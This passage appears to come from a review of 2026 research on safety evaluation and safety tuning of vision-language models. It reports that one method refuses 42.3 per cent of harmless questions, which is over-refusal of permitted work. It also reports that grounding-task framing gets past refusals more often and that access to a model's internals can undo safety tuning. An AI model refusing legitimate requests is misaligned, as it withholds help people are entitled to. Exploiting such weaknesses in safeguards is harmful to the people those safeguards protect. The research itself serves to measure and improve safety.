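A higher score on a test of combined text and images may not mean that a model has learned robust safety. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on just 1,400 synthetic examples, half of them harmless. Safe responses on SIUO rose from 26.3 to 69.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for Pragma-VL, a method that uses reinforcement learning and needs far more resources. The model tuned on 1,400 examples refused 7.0 per cent of VLGuard's harmless questions, while Pragma-VL refused 42.3 per cent. Those examples targeted the kind of harm that SIUO tests, so the results don't show that lighter tuning is better in general. Lee, Shu and Xiong argue from them that similar scores can come from very different training, and in later experiments they found that someone with access to a model's internals could still undo much of its safety.

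*The Uncontrolled Variable*, a 2026 audit, reports that refusals also depend on how the user attaches an image and on image properties unrelated to the request. The same model may therefore get different safety scores on the same questions when tested with different software.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 15,401 harmful items in two formats, as questions about an image and as grounding tasks, in which the model has to point to something in the image. Models refused the grounding version much less often. Fine-tuning that included harmless examples answered by the model itself improved refusals in both formats, limited over-refusal, and also worked on a kind of harm absent from the training data. The tuning moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests towards a direction it already used for refusing, and barely moved those of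 harmless ones. This supports the view that safety tuning can reconnect harmful requests to an existing refusal mechanism, at least in models that still have one.
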